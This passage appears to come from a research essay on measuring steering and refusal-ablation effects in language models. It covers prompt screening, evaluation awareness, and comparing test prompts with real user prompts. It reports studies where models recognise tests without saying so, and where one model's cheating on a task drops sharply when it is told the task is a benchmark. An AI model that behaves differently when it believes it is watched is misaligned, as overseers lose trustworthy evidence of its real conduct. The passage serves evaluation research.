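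Screening prompts can inflate the reported effect. Suppose steering has an average effect of 0.60 on 80 of 200 candidate prompts and 0.05 on the other 120. The average over all 200 is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27, but a study that drops the 120 will report 0.60. Readers can calculate the overall average if the study also reports how many prompts it dropped and the average effect on them.

Reweighting the real results would be harder. Each of the six sets has 16 prompts and equal weight, so borderline-harmful requests make up a sixth of the total, probably far more than in most products. To correct for this, researchers would need a reliable estimate of the effect in each set. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues estimated the side effects from two separate halves of the prompts and subtracted each pair's average across the six sets. The set-specific remainders correlated at only 0.28 between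 the halves. Most of the apparent differences between sets could therefore be noise, and 16 prompts per set are too few for reweighting.

### Models that recognise tests

Prompts with the same topic, length and language can still differ in whether the model treats them as a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that linear probes could separate real evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes may partly detect differences in style, but the model's activations still differ between the two kinds of prompt. The effect of an intervention depends on the model's other activations, so it could also differ between evaluation and deployment.

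The published rates at which models recognise tests are high, but they measure different things. Anthropic looked for signs in Claude Mythos 5.2's activations that the model treated an audit as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have gone from almost no recognition to near the level of US models within a few months.

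Counts of how often a model mentions being tested can be misleading, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

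All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warning. Harder scenarios may have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures, and the test and real cases were only approximately matched. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that test results are always biased in the same direction.

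In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt for a task on which models tend to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This is one task, and peralice calls the work tentative. If ablating some feature stopped all of Fable 5.2's cheating, the measured effect would be 34 percentage points without the line and 7 with it.

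More realistic wording probably won't solve this on its own, because wording is only one of the clues. OpenAI warns that even replayed user conversations can look artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers, and that each generation of models detects more such clues, Infobae reports. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. It also acknowledges that its measures of recognition are imperfect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A lower measured recognition rate on a more realistic test could therefore mean that the model recognizes the test less often, or only that its outputs show this less often.

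### The same intervention on tests and on user prompts

The obvious experiment is to apply the same intervention to test prompts and real user prompts, then compare the effects. Very few published studies do this, and the closest one isn't about refusal. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They then steered it with a direction computed from prompts that describe the situation as an evaluation or as deployment. The table shows how often the symbol appeared on three benchmarks and on WildChat.

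| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards "evaluation" | Steered towards "deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (user conversations) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

Steering towards "evaluation" raised the rate by 22.7 points on WildChat. Across the 13 benchmarks, the change ranged from −0.6 to +52.1 points, so a team with only one benchmark could have badly misjudged the effect on WildChat. Some of this range comes from ceilings, since the rate on MMLU had no room to rise. The plain average over the 13 benchmarks was 24.3 points, close to the WildChat figure, but this is probably partly luck, because a different selection of benchmarks would have a different average. Steering towards "deployment" changed the rate by an average of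 −9.4 points on the benchmarks and by −13.9 points on WildChat.

This is weak evidence about deployment. The symbol is an artificial behaviour, and WildChat only approximates real traffic. The researchers also used WildChat conversations both to train the model and to choose the steering strength, so the steering could work better on WildChat than on other user prompts.

The same direction gave a starker contrast when used as a probe. Just before the model began to reason, it predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.931 on BBH and 0.477, or about chance, on WildChat. The high score is suspect because every BBH prompt opened with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the symbol almost perfectly. Validating the probe only on BBH would not have revealed that it would fail on user conversations, where steering along the same direction worked.

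To test a refusal feature, a developer could replay a random sample of its deployment logs with and without the feature ablated, do the same with a benchmark's prompts, and compare the effects within each stratum. Replaying logs avoids switching off refusal for real users, but if the developer has to simulate tools, the model may detect that they are simulated.

If an intervention is harmless, such as steering towards shorter answers, the developer can run a better test by applying it to a random half of users and comparing the two halves. This measures the deployment effect directly, without strata, simulated tools or assumptions about coverage. The test needs more data because the two versions run on different prompts, but a large product has plenty. For a yes-or-no behaviour that occurs about half the time, 10,000 users in each half, with one reply from each, give a margin of error of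 about 1.4 percentage points.
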